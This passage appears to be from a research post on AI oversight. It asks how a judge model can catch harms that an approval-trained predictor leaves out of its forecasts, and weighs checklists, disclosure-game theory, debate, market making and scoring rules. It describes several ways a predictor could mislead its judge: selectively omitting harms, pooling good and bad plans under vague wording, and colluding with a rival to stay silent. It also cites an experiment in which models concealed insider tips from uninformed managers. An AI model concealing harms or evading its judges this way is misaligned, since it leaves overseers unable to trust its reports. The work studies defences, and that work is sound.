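The description lists only the four items in *S*₁. Questions about those four get the same answers in both situations, so a judge can't tell the situations apart until it asks about lead, even if it knows exactly how harmful lead is. Telling the judge that the plan has five material consequences would reveal that the description is incomplete, but not what is missing.

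This proves that such a reviewer can't guarantee completeness, though it may still notice some omissions. Chen and colleagues tested how often a reviewer notices them. They gave GPT-5.1 lists of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a draft answer meant to list the words that fit. Some drafts were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The model then proposed corrections.

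The judge caught 94.3% of the wrong words, but it also proposed removals in 64.0% of the correct drafts. It restored 63.6% of the missing words, but proposed additions in 54.4% of the correct drafts. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a gain of 0.30 for wrong words and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier run gave 0.28 and 0.04. The subtraction may understate the gain for missing words, because restoring the specific missing word is harder than adding any word. But the gain for wrong words was much larger in both runs.

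Reasoning would probably help here, because a model can test the 15 words one after another. In a related experiment, GPT-5.1's F1 was 0.26 lower when it listed all the words that fit a rule than when it judged each word individually, and a small amount of reasoning cut that difference to 0.01. When models wrote tests for computer programs, where no simple rule generates the answers, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 substantially but didn't help GPT-5.1. Forecasting looks more like writing tests, because the judge has no list of candidate consequences to check.

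Repeated review can therefore make a text more accurate without making it more complete. If each round only deletes false entries, the omissions remain.

### What the judge needs to see

The evidence a judge receives can matter more than which model is the judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges different material and measured how well they found errors. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant, which answered questions using retrieved passages, replied that it couldn't tell from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

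The researchers, who work for a company called Hosho, compared three judges. The most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so random guessing would score about 0.5. On one collection of texts, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the source did much better than the strongest without it. These tests mostly concern statements that conflict with a source rather than omissions.

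A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that it found with the whole source. But relevance meant closeness to the claims under review, so this shortcut could fail badly for omissions. If a program searched the utility's files for passages similar to a description of money, taste, by-products and retraining, it would be unlikely to select the one about old pipes.

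Research on half-truths avoids this difficulty by using evidence that already points to the missing detail. Singamsetty and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.72 with PolitiFact's full explanations, which averaged six sentences, and 0.82 when a program cut them to the one or two most relevant sentences. A human fact-checker had already written down what the claim left out, so the classifier only had to recognise the omission.

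### Forecasts have no transcript

All these methods compare a text with an existing source, such as a poem, a recorded conversation or a fact-checker's article, but a predictor keeps no such record of what it expects.

A knowledgeable judge can still notice some omissions because it has its own sense of what a text should cover. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Biro and others, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients without a source document. The physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors, though only roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task differed from checking clinical notes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people with relevant training may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions.

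Developers could give the judge a substitute for the transcript, such as a standard checklist, a second model's forecast or records of similar past actions. Each can supply consequences for the judge to look for, so the check depends less on what the judge comes up with on its own.

### A standard checklist

A checklist for changes to a water supply could include the question "How will this affect metals in customers' pipes?" The judge would then have something specific to look for. A predictor optimized for approval would have to disclose the lead, leave the question visibly unanswered, or write something false, which a fact-check might catch.

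A checklist still covers only the harms that its writers anticipated. A predictor could also answer the question about metals with "97% of homes are unaffected", which is true and would complete that item. To prevent this, the writers would have to ask for the number of homes affected and the amount of lead in their water.

A longer checklist would catch more omissions but also raise more false alarms. Fox and colleagues tested one method that checked about 62 facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes because no real note includes that many. When they set their pipeline to flag missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of complete notes. So someone has to decide which questions on a checklist matter enough to block a plan.

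### A second model's forecast

A second model could read the plan and list its consequences without seeing the predictor's description. The judge would then check the description for each item on that list. If the second model had just read the description's points about money, taste, by-products and retraining, it might organise its own forecast around them. It also needs the same documents as the predictor. If only the predictor has read the utility's survey of old pipes, the second model may have no reason to mention lead.

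A second model's forecast is most useful when approval training has taught the predictor to leave out harms and the second model has had no such training. It helps less when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose each model mentions lead for 80% of the plans that would release it. Both would omit it for 4% of those plans if their misses were independent, but for 20% if they always missed the same plans. Then the second forecast would reveal none of the predictor's omissions of lead.

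Asking the same model repeatedly is a weak way to get a second opinion. When Chen and colleagues sampled ten lists from each of several older models, no model's ten lists together contained more than 55% of the correct entries. Developers could instead use a model from another company, or reward a second model for finding harms that the predictor left out.

The second forecast can also be wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a plausible but incorrect document raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Even a correct document can mislead if the judge treats it as a model answer. When the researchers gave the judge a good reference summary along with a news article, the judge lost 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, and so are many different forecasts of a plan. Turning the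 second forecast into questions about particular harms would probably be safer than asking whether the two forecasts match.

### Records of similar past actions

If other utilities have made the same change, their records may show what happened to the water. A judge could list the recorded consequences and check whether the description covers each one. This could catch a harm that neither the checklist's writers nor a second model had thought of, provided someone measured it. Developers could also use these outcomes to score forecasts during training.

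The records have to come from places that are alike in the ways that affect the outcome. Twenty towns with new pipes might report no lead, and a judge that read their records could become more confident in a description that left lead out. The right comparison is with towns that have old pipes, but someone who picks records by the name of the disinfectant wouldn't know to check the pipes.

Finding a rare harm takes many records. If a harm follows 10% of similar changes, the chance that none of 20 independent records includes it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it follows 1% of them, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Slow harms may be missing even when they are common, because a town that changed its water last year hasn't seen the effects yet. The utility also depends on other utilities having made the change, tested the water and published the results.

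Developers could combine the three substitutes into one list, so that each covers some of the others' gaps. But the false alarms would also add up. If each substitute alone led the judge to reject 5% of complete descriptions, and these errors were independent, the judge would reject about 14% of complete descriptions. The combined list would still omit lead if the disinfectant is new, the checklist has no question about pipes, and the second model hasn't seen the survey.

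## What silence reveals, and what rival predictors add

A judge who has no list of facts to check a description against can still consider the interests and information of whoever wrote it. If the predictor benefits from approval and has information about what the disinfectant does to old pipes, it would probably have mentioned any good news about them, so its silence is a bad sign. Economists have worked out when this inference succeeds, and have studied what happens when a second source with the opposite interest can supply the missing fact.

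### Why hiding bad news can fail

The usual starting points for this theory are two 1981 papers, Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Sanford Grossman's paper on warranties and disclosure. Milgrom and Grossman considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove any true statement about it. The seller can stay silent but can't lie, and the buyer knows that the seller is informed. Under these conditions, the seller reveals everything.

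Suppose a plan's outcome is a number from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The predictor can either prove the outcome to a judge or say nothing, and it does whichever makes the judge's estimate higher. If the judge inferred nothing from silence, it would estimate 5, so the predictor would prove any outcome above 5. But then silence means that the outcome is between 0 and 5, and the judge's estimate drops to 2.5. Now the predictor does better by proving outcomes between 2.5 and 5 too. The estimate after silence keeps halving, to 1.25, then to 0.625, and by the tenth round it is about 0.01. Economists call this unraveling.

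This works even if the predictor doesn't value honesty, because it discloses a 3 to keep the judge from assuming something worse. The predictor doesn't have to reason about the judge either, since approval training would reward disclosure if the judge scored silence low. The approval training described earlier discouraged disclosure because its judge treated an unmentioned harm as no harm.

A predictor's silence about the pipes is suspicious only if it could have proved good news about them. Forecasts make this assumption hard to meet, because nobody can prove before the change that the lead will stay in the pipes. At most, the predictor can point to evidence, such as a survey showing that the old pipes have a protective lining.

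### When the predictor might not know

The judge also can't be sure that the predictor is informed. A predictor that doesn't mention lead may be hiding it or may never have thought of the pipes. Ronald Dye modelled this problem in 1985. The sender in his model may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none (Jiang, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, 2019).

The effect is easy to calculate for outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor is uninformed, and suppose an informed predictor discloses only outcomes above some threshold *t*. Silence then has two possible causes. With probability *q* the predictor knows nothing, and the average outcome is 1/2. With probability (1 − *q*)*t* it is hiding an outcome below *t*, and the average is *t*/2. So after silence the judge's best estimate is

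*V* = [*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

A predictor whose outcome is exactly *t* must do equally well by disclosing and by staying silent. If silence paid better, it would hide the outcome, and if silence paid worse, predictors with slightly lower outcomes would disclose theirs too. Setting *V* = *t* and multiplying out gives

(1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0

and the positive solution is

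*t* = (√*q* − *q*) / (1 − *q*) = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If *q* = 1/4, the threshold is (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3, so the worst third of outcomes stays hidden. Substituting *t* back into the bottom of the fraction for *V* shows that the total probability of silence is √*q*. On the scale from 0 to 10, this gives:

| Chance that the predictor is uninformed | Hidden outcomes | How often the predictor is silent | Share of silences that hide a known outcome |
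|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.91 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | Below 1.67 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | Below 3.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | Below 4.44 | 80% | 20% |

Even slight doubt about what information the predictor has therefore lets it withhold a lot. If it lacks information only 1% of the time, it still stays silent 10% of the time, and in nine out of ten of those silences it is withholding information.

The judge's estimates in this model are correct on average. When *q* is 1/4, half the silences conceal outcomes that average 1.67, and half come from predictors that have no information, where outcomes average 5. The judge's estimate is 3.33, the average of the two. But that is too high for every plan whose predictor is concealing an outcome. A judge that approved any plan with an estimate above 3 would approve every plan whose predictor was silent, including one with an outcome of 0.

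Developers can reduce selective reporting by making ignorance a less plausible explanation for the predictor's omissions. For example, they could give the predictor the utility's survey of old pipes and tell the judge that it has the survey. The judge still can't be certain that the predictor connected the survey with the disinfectant.

### When the judge can't tell how much there is to know

In Dye's model, the predictor has one finding or none. Real predictors can have any number, and the judge doesn't know how many, so however many it sees, the predictor could be withholding another. If the judge knew that the predictor had exactly five findings and saw only four, it could guess that the fifth was bad.

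Jiang analyses this problem using new hedge funds, which trade with their own money before they accept outside investors. A fund then shows investors part of its trading record, but they don't know when trading began. The manager can drop weeks from the start of the record but can't remove a bad week from the middle. Suppose the weekly returns, from oldest to newest, were low, low, high, high, low, high. Investors score the record by subtracting the number of low weeks from the number of high ones. The full record scores 0, while the last four weeks score 2, so the manager would like to pretend that the fund is four weeks old. However long a record the manager shows, investors can't rule out that there were bad weeks before it.

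In Jiang's model, managers sometimes include early low returns that make their record look worse. This can happen when a fund's record looks bad whatever starting point the manager chooses. If all managers of such funds showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager whose record was only slightly bad would do better to show it. In equilibrium, managers with bad records therefore send a variety of messages, some of which contain unfavourable weeks that they could have dropped. Investors respond to these messages just as they would if those weeks had been left out.

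So a judge shouldn't treat a few admitted drawbacks as a sign that the list is complete. The disinfectant description that left out the lead did mention retraining. Jiang also cites a 2011 model by Wioletta Dziuda in which some senders always report everything, and the others include some bad news to pass for them. A predictor could learn to do the same if judges trusted descriptions more when they contained a drawback or two.

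### Why a yes-or-no verdict leaves room to hide

Unraveling also requires the judge to respond to every small improvement in the news, but many judges can only approve or reject. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) show in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that this restriction is enough to let the predictor hide information, even when it is always informed and can prove everything it knows.

Their example is a seller who knows a product's quality, which is again spread evenly from 0 to 10. In the simplest version, the buyer will buy only if she expects a quality of at least 7.5. The seller can prove any true statement, including a vague one, so he could tell her "the quality is at least 5" whenever that is true. Such products average 7.5, so she buys, and half of what she buys is below her standard. A seller whose product is a 9 could prove it but has no reason to, because he already has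 the sale.

The pattern is stranger when the buyer has a third option. Suppose she should buy nothing if the expected quality is below 5, the basic product if it is between 5 and 7.5, and a more expensive bundle if it is higher. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and 0.5 from the basic product. His best strategy is to group qualities between 2.5 and 3.1 with those above 6.9. He proves to her that the quality is in one of these two ranges, and she buys the bundle because the average across both is 7.5. One in six of these bundles contains a product she shouldn't have bought at all.

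Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, and the buyer prefers it, but the players may not reach it. A predictor that writes for a yes-or-no judge can likewise describe good and mediocre plans in the same vague terms, as long as the group as a whole is just good enough to approve. Developers could prevent this by having the judge give a finely graded score and rewarding the predictor in proportion to it.

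Unraveling can also fail when full disclosure brings the sender no benefit. For example, a shopper who proves exactly how much she would pay may be charged that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broad class of disclosure games and finds outcomes ranging from full revelation to none.

A predictor may also lose something by disclosing. If it has a word limit, for example, mentioning pipes means leaving something else out. Suppose disclosing an outcome takes 1 point off its payoff, on the scale from 0 to 10. If it hides everything below *t*, silence is worth *t*/2. At the threshold, disclosure and silence are worth the same, so *t* − 1 = *t*/2 and *t* = 2. The predictor therefore hides every outcome below 2, even though the judge knows it is informed. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers losses that vary unpredictably. It shows that if an equilibrium with partial disclosure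 exists, the equilibrium with full disclosure fails a standard test of whether some senders could make a new statement that a listener would have good reason to believe. It also shows that multiplying the stakes and the losses by the same factor doesn't change how often senders disclose, so higher stakes don't produce fuller descriptions if the loss from disclosing grows in proportion.

### How people and language models respond to silence

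All of these models assume that the judge is good at interpreting silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game where one person held private information and could choose to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses.

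The senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. A predictor could learn to do the same in training, where it would encounter the judge's reactions thousands of times. The judge is less likely to get the feedback that helped the human receivers, because outcomes may take years to appear.

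Whether language models are sceptical about silence is largely an open question. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey (1674 to 1913). Each model received the prosecution's evidence in three batches and estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without special instructions, models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave more weight to stronger evidence, and the order of the evidence only partly affected their estimates. Large models' estimates correlated moderately with those implied by probability theory.

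But every model had seen all the evidence by the third batch, in an order set by a fixed schedule. No prosecutor was choosing what to leave out, so the experiment didn't test how models interpret silence. Researchers could easily test this directly by telling a model how the sender is rewarded and what the sender can prove, withholding a fact, and comparing the model's estimate with the one Dye's formula gives.

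### What it costs to assume the worst

Developers could instruct the judge to treat every silence as the worst possible news. An informed predictor would then disclose everything, since any outcome beats 0. But this rule penalizes plans whose predictor actually lacks the information.

Suppose the judge announces in advance that it will score silence as *s*, and wants its estimates to be as accurate as possible. An informed predictor hides every outcome below *s*. With outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *q* = 1/4, the judge's average squared error is

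*s*³/4 + (*s* − 1/2)²/4 + 1/48

where the first term comes from hidden outcomes and the rest from ignorance. Converted to the scale from 0 to 10, the errors are:

| Score for silence | What an informed predictor hides | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (assume the worst) | Nothing | 8.3 |
| 3.33 | Outcomes below 3.33 | 3.7 |
| 5 (take silence at face value) | Outcomes below 5 | 5.2 |

The most accurate policy is to score silence at 3.33, as the judge does in Dye's model, and it means tolerating some hiding. Assuming the worst is even less accurate than taking silence at face value. This agrees with a more general theorem that Jiang attributes to Hart and colleagues (2017). In games of this kind, if senders tell the truth whenever it doesn't leave them worse off, a receiver can't do better by committing to another policy in advance.

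A utility might reasonably accept less accurate estimates in return for fewer harmful approvals, because lead in 3,000 homes is much worse than losing $400,000 a year. But any real description leaves out almost everything, so a judge that assumed the worst about every unmentioned subject would reject all plans. A predictor trained against that judge would learn to fill its descriptions with statements that fire hydrants, fish tanks and the like would be unaffected. Scepticism is more practical when it applies only to a short list of required subjects, because the list determines which omissions count.

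### Adding a rival

A second predictor with the opposite goal could save the judge from having to guess what the first one's silence means. If developers reward one predictor when the judge approves the disinfectant and another when the judge rejects it, the first will mention the savings, the taste and the by-products, for a total of +7. The second will mention retraining and lead, for a total of −13. Each description is selective, but together they include all five consequences and give the correct total of −6.

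*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that this kind of competition brings out all the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated judge who knows what the parties want, and what there is to know, may not need competition. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed judge, competition is generally not enough, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, two companies selling similar disinfectants may compete for the same contract, but neither gains by mentioning that both products release lead.

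*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through this kind of competition. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. That agent wins and the other loses. When the system has to decide on actions, it holds one debate per action.

The paper's main example is about an omission in a debate over where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the second statement would choose Bali without considering passports, and one who stopped after the third would choose Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate ends when one agent no longer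 expects to change the judge's mind and gives up.

This back-and-forth solves a problem that the test of adding one fact at a time could not. If a rival says that the disinfectant involves a toxic chemical, the predictor can answer that the dose is harmless, so the judge gets the fact with its context.

Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The corresponding claim for selective reports would be that it is harder to hide a fact than to mention it. This seems right when the rival knows the fact, because mentioning it takes one sentence, but the claim doesn't apply to facts the rival doesn't know.

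Debate could also make claims of ignorance easier to check. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent for admitting it doesn't know, but only if it can defend the admission. If a predictor said that nobody can tell whether the pipes will release lead, its rival could win by producing the survey and explaining what it implies. In terms of Dye's model, this makes it harder for a predictor to pass off withheld information as ignorance. Debate doesn't help when the predictor should have admitted ignorance but its rival can't show that.

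### Many small omissions

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, but this is a weakness when a description leaves out many harms that matter only in total. In an earlier example, a plan scored +6 while its description omitted a hundred harms worth −5 each. A rival that names one of them lowers the score to +1, and the judge still approves the plan.

Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Their example is counting prime numbers, but the method works just as well for harms. The rival claims that the hundred harms total −500. If the predictor disputes this, the rival divides them into two groups of 50 and gives a total for each. The predictor has to say which total is wrong, the rival divides that group, and so on. After seven divisions they disagree about a single harm, which the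 judge can check. The judge never reads the whole list, and a rival that invented the −500 would lose.

The method relies on simple addition, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when considerations combine in more complicated ways. For example, two chemicals might each be safe alone but corrode pipes together. A list of separate harms would not show this unless the rival listed the combination as its own item.

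### Questions from the judge

The judge could also break the decision into smaller questions. Beth Barnes did this for the vacation example in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. Someone choosing a destination might ask which climates they like, what flights cost, whether they need a passport for each place and whether theirs is ready.

A direct question about old pipes works like an item on a checklist, because the predictor can no longer leave out the lead without making the omission noticeable. The judge can also ask again after an evasive answer, which a checklist can't do. But the predictor can still say that it doesn't know, so Dye's problem remains.

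Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to lie when the reader has no other source of information. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model plays a stock trader who has acted on a secret tip about a merger. The trader must later say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Its manager either already knows about the tip or knows only what the trader reports. With the uninformed manager, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for a Gemma model and 13 points higher for a Qwen model, although lying earned no more money than telling the truth. The size of the effect also varied with the framing of the scenario. A judge that depends entirely on the predictor is in the uninformed manager's position, so telling the predictor that the judge has other sources may help.

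### A verdict that no further argument would change

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, uses a rival differently. One model predicts what a human judge will think at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, then writes text to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The name comes from financial markets, where a price is stable only if nobody can profit by moving it.

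For the disinfectant, the first model might start by predicting a 90% chance of approval. The adversary mentions the lead, and the prediction falls to 5%. The adversary now gains by raising the prediction, so it writes that 97% of homes are unaffected, which might bring the prediction up to 20%. It can then add that the other 3% is 3,000 homes. Once the judge has read both wordings, neither should have much further effect, and the prediction settles. Eventually the first model should learn to give the settled answer immediately. Developers would then discard the adversary and use the first model alone.

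The aim resembles a verdict gap of zero, because a judge who would not change their verdict on learning any further fact is in much the same position as one who knows everything relevant. This setup differs from the test of single additions in that the adversary can present several harms together and a later round can supply missing context.

Hubinger's design needs an adversary that optimizes only its next statement. He also discusses an older proposal by Katja Grace, which would reward an informant whenever its information changed the judge's mind. An informant that planned ahead could get more reward by revealing the information in small pieces. Revealing all five of the disinfectant's consequences at once moves the judge's total by 6 points, from 0 to −6. Revealing them one at a time moves it by 4, 1, 2, 1 and 12 points, or 20 altogether.

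A commenter on the post pointed out that a judge can stop changing its mind without being right. Hubinger acknowledges a related risk, that false arguments might convince people more than true ones. He hopes the adversary could expose earlier falsehoods by questioning a saved copy of the model that wrote them. The commenter also argued that debate can use far more information for the same amount of reading. In the example with a hundred harms, a debate needs to divide the harms about seven times, while a judge in the market would have to see every harm, because it has no reason to trust the adversary's total. The adversary could cite the first model's predictions for smaller groups of harms, but the judge would then rely on predictions it can't check.

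### What experiments have found

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2018 that resembles selective reporting. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a simple program that saw nothing else. Neither agent could lie about a pixel, so the dishonest one could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents had to name their digits in advance, which mattered because the dishonest agent did much better when it could adapt its claim to the pixels. Naming two digits also narrows the judge's choice, which may explain part of the gain.

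Later experiments used text. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries written by humans. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and language models answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Debate also worked better than hearing from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer.

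Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat the single advocate on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the advocate's side at random. Debate was also clearly better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks. A predictor that has read the survey of old pipes has the same kind of advantage over its judge. In these experiments, though, both debaters could see a text that contained the answer, and nobody has such a text for what the disinfectant will do.

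The newer evidence on market making is less direct. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, prompted two copies of the same model to play the two roles. The first copy gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. The second wrote an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, and the first then answered again. The researchers stopped the exchange after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. They then compared the accuracy of the final answer with that of the first.

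| Model family | Average change on factual questions (TruthfulQA) | Average change on questions of justice (ETHICS) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | −0.9 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. Llama 70B gained 17 points on factual questions, while OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each got worse on four of the five sets of questions. Gho and colleagues suggest that large models gain less because they start with high accuracy.

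The stopping rule is also looser than Hubinger's idea of a settled verdict. Probabilities of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.58 would count as settled, even though the last step changes the answer from no to yes. More importantly, the researchers didn't train the models for these roles and assumed that both models took part in good faith, and every question had a known answer. The results show that a model can benefit from arguing with a copy of itself, but not that a rival would expose a harm that a predictor had learned to leave out.

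### Where a rival falls short

A rival can point out an omission only if it has the missing information. In a debate between copies of one model, both sides have the same knowledge, so the rival has what it needs to expose anything the predictor deliberately hides. But the rival also shares the predictor's blind spots, as a second forecast from the same model would, so developers could add another rival built on a different model.

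The two sides might also agree to keep quiet. If each side's only goal is to win the current debate, such an agreement is unstable. If both stay silent about lead and each wins half the time, either could win almost every time by mentioning it. This protection disappears if the developers reward both sides for approved plans, or if the models have goals beyond the current debate. Hubinger worries about the second possibility, because an agent that tries to maximise its reward across many debates might behave deceptively in some of them.

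A rival predictor could get worse at catching omissions even if the predictors are honest during training. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and then forget how to point out flaws, so an agent that goes back to lying wins for a while. The same could happen with omissions, because a rival that has seen only complete descriptions for a long time gets no practice in noticing incomplete ones. Developers could keep it in practice by mixing in descriptions from earlier, less complete versions of the predictor.

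Some objections are too long for the judge to check. Suppose the case for lead rests on 100 steps of chemistry, and the judge assesses each step correctly 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Debate can help by letting the predictor name the first step it disputes, so the judge has to check only that one. But the judge may not understand the disputed step. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people can judge such debates well.

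An objection can also be true but misleading. A rival that developers reward for rejections has an incentive to mention a toxic chemical and leave out the dose. The predictor can correct this only if it has another turn. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for its opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still changing a lot at the end, the debate was too short to rely on. A longer debate may not settle a vague objection, such as "this product has never been used in a town with pipes like these", which is true of many harmless products.

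A good rival would still make a large search safer. In the earlier example, five harmful plans out of 10,000 had descriptions that left out the harm. The system could debate the best-looking plan and move to the next only if the judge rejected it, so it wouldn't have to debate all 10,000. If the five harmful plans ranked highest and the rival exposed each one independently 90% of the time, it would stop all five in 59% of searches, and the system would carry out a harmful plan in the other 41%.

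The most basic difficulty is that debate needs something the judge can look at to settle a disagreement. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In the experiment with digits, the agents could always show another pixel. A predictor and its rival can show the judge the survey of old pipes, the chemistry and the results from other towns, but if they still disagree about how much lead will reach the taps, only testing the water can settle it.

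## Training for completeness by scoring forecasts

Once someone has tested the water, developers can check whether the description left out the lead. They can then score the description and use such scores to train the predictor. How complete its descriptions become depends largely on how the score treats outcomes they don't mention.

### Making silence costly

A scoring rule compares a forecast with what happened and returns a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best score it can expect by reporting its true belief. A common example is squared error, which gives a penalty of (*r* − *θ*)², where *r* is the probability the forecaster reports for an event and *θ* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

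To score a description this way, developers also have to decide what probability to assign to an event it doesn't mention. One natural choice is the base rate *b*, which is how often the event follows actions of the same kind. If 2% of disinfectant changes release lead, a description that doesn't mention lead counts as forecasting a 2% chance of its release.

Suppose the predictor believes the probability is *p*. Its expected penalty for reporting *r* is

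*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right is the same whatever the predictor reports. The second is zero only when *r* = *p*, which shows that the rule is proper. Silence means *r* = *b*, so it costs the predictor an extra (*p* − *b*)² on average. With *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.02, that is 0.28², or 0.0784:

| What the description says about lead | Penalty if lead appears | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
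|---|---|---|---|
| "30% chance" | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nothing (counts as 2%) | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 0.2884 |
| "No lead" | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| "Lead will appear" | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

A forecast that doesn't mention lead scores better in the 70% of cases where no lead appears. Its average score is worse because the penalty is much larger in the other 30%, so the predictor has to learn from many scored forecasts rather than one.

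Omitting a change in taste carries the same penalty of 0.0784. Developers can correct this by multiplying each penalty by the importance of the event, such as 12 for lead and 1 for taste. The rule stays proper if the weights don't depend on what the predictor reports. The weights must also be large enough to outweigh any other reward. If the predictor still earned one point for approval, as in approval training, it would gain by leaving out the lead unless the weight on lead was above about 12.8 (1/0.0784).

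Leaving out an outcome doesn't worsen the predictor's score when *p* equals *b*, even if the risk is large. If 40% of such changes released lead and the predictor had no reason to think this one was different, it could omit the lead without a penalty. The judge would then need to know the base rates and take silence to mean that the risk is the usual one.

A more serious gap is that the total penalty is a sum over a list of questions, so an event that isn't on the list adds nothing to it. If the list covers only money, taste, by-products and retraining, a description that omits the lead can get a perfect score. Larger weights don't help, because there is no penalty for them to multiply.

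### Turning prose into answers

A description is prose, so it has to be converted into reports that the rule can score. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, designed a method for this and tested it on peer reviews of homework in university courses. The instructor's own review of each piece of homework serves as the reference.

A language model first reads all the instructor's reviews for one assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. For each point, it records whether each review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. The share that agree becomes the base rate. The model then classifies the student's review the same way, and a proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's. If the student doesn't mention a point, the rule scores the base rate instead.

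For forecasts, the references could be reports on what happened after similar actions. Fewer events would be missing from the list of questions, because developers could write it after the results came in. If one town's report mentioned lead, the list would include lead even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. A predictor without access to the questions in advance would also have an incentive to mention any event to which it assigns an unusually high probability.

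But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* that the scores stay proper even if the language model extracts the wrong points. A student still can't gain by misreporting, but properness isn't evidence that the list of points is good, since a list of questions about the colour of the utility's trucks would also give a proper score.

Both studies assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the base rate. This suits homework, where a student has either found the mistake or missed it, but most forecasts fall between the two. If the conversion allowed only "yes", "no" and silence, a predictor that gave a point a 30% chance of being true would choose silence under squared error, because silence has the lowest expected penalty of the three, 0.2884. It would answer "yes" only when it put the chance above 51%.

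The V-shaped rule, which Wu and Hartline use for text, doesn't have this problem. If the base rate of lead is 2%, a prediction that doesn't mention lead scores 0.5, while a warning scores 1 if lead appears and about 0.49 if it doesn't. A warning therefore has the higher expected score whenever the predictor's probability of lead is above 2%. But a 3% risk and a 90% risk lead to the same warning, so a forecasting version would do better to extract a probability from the text and use squared error.

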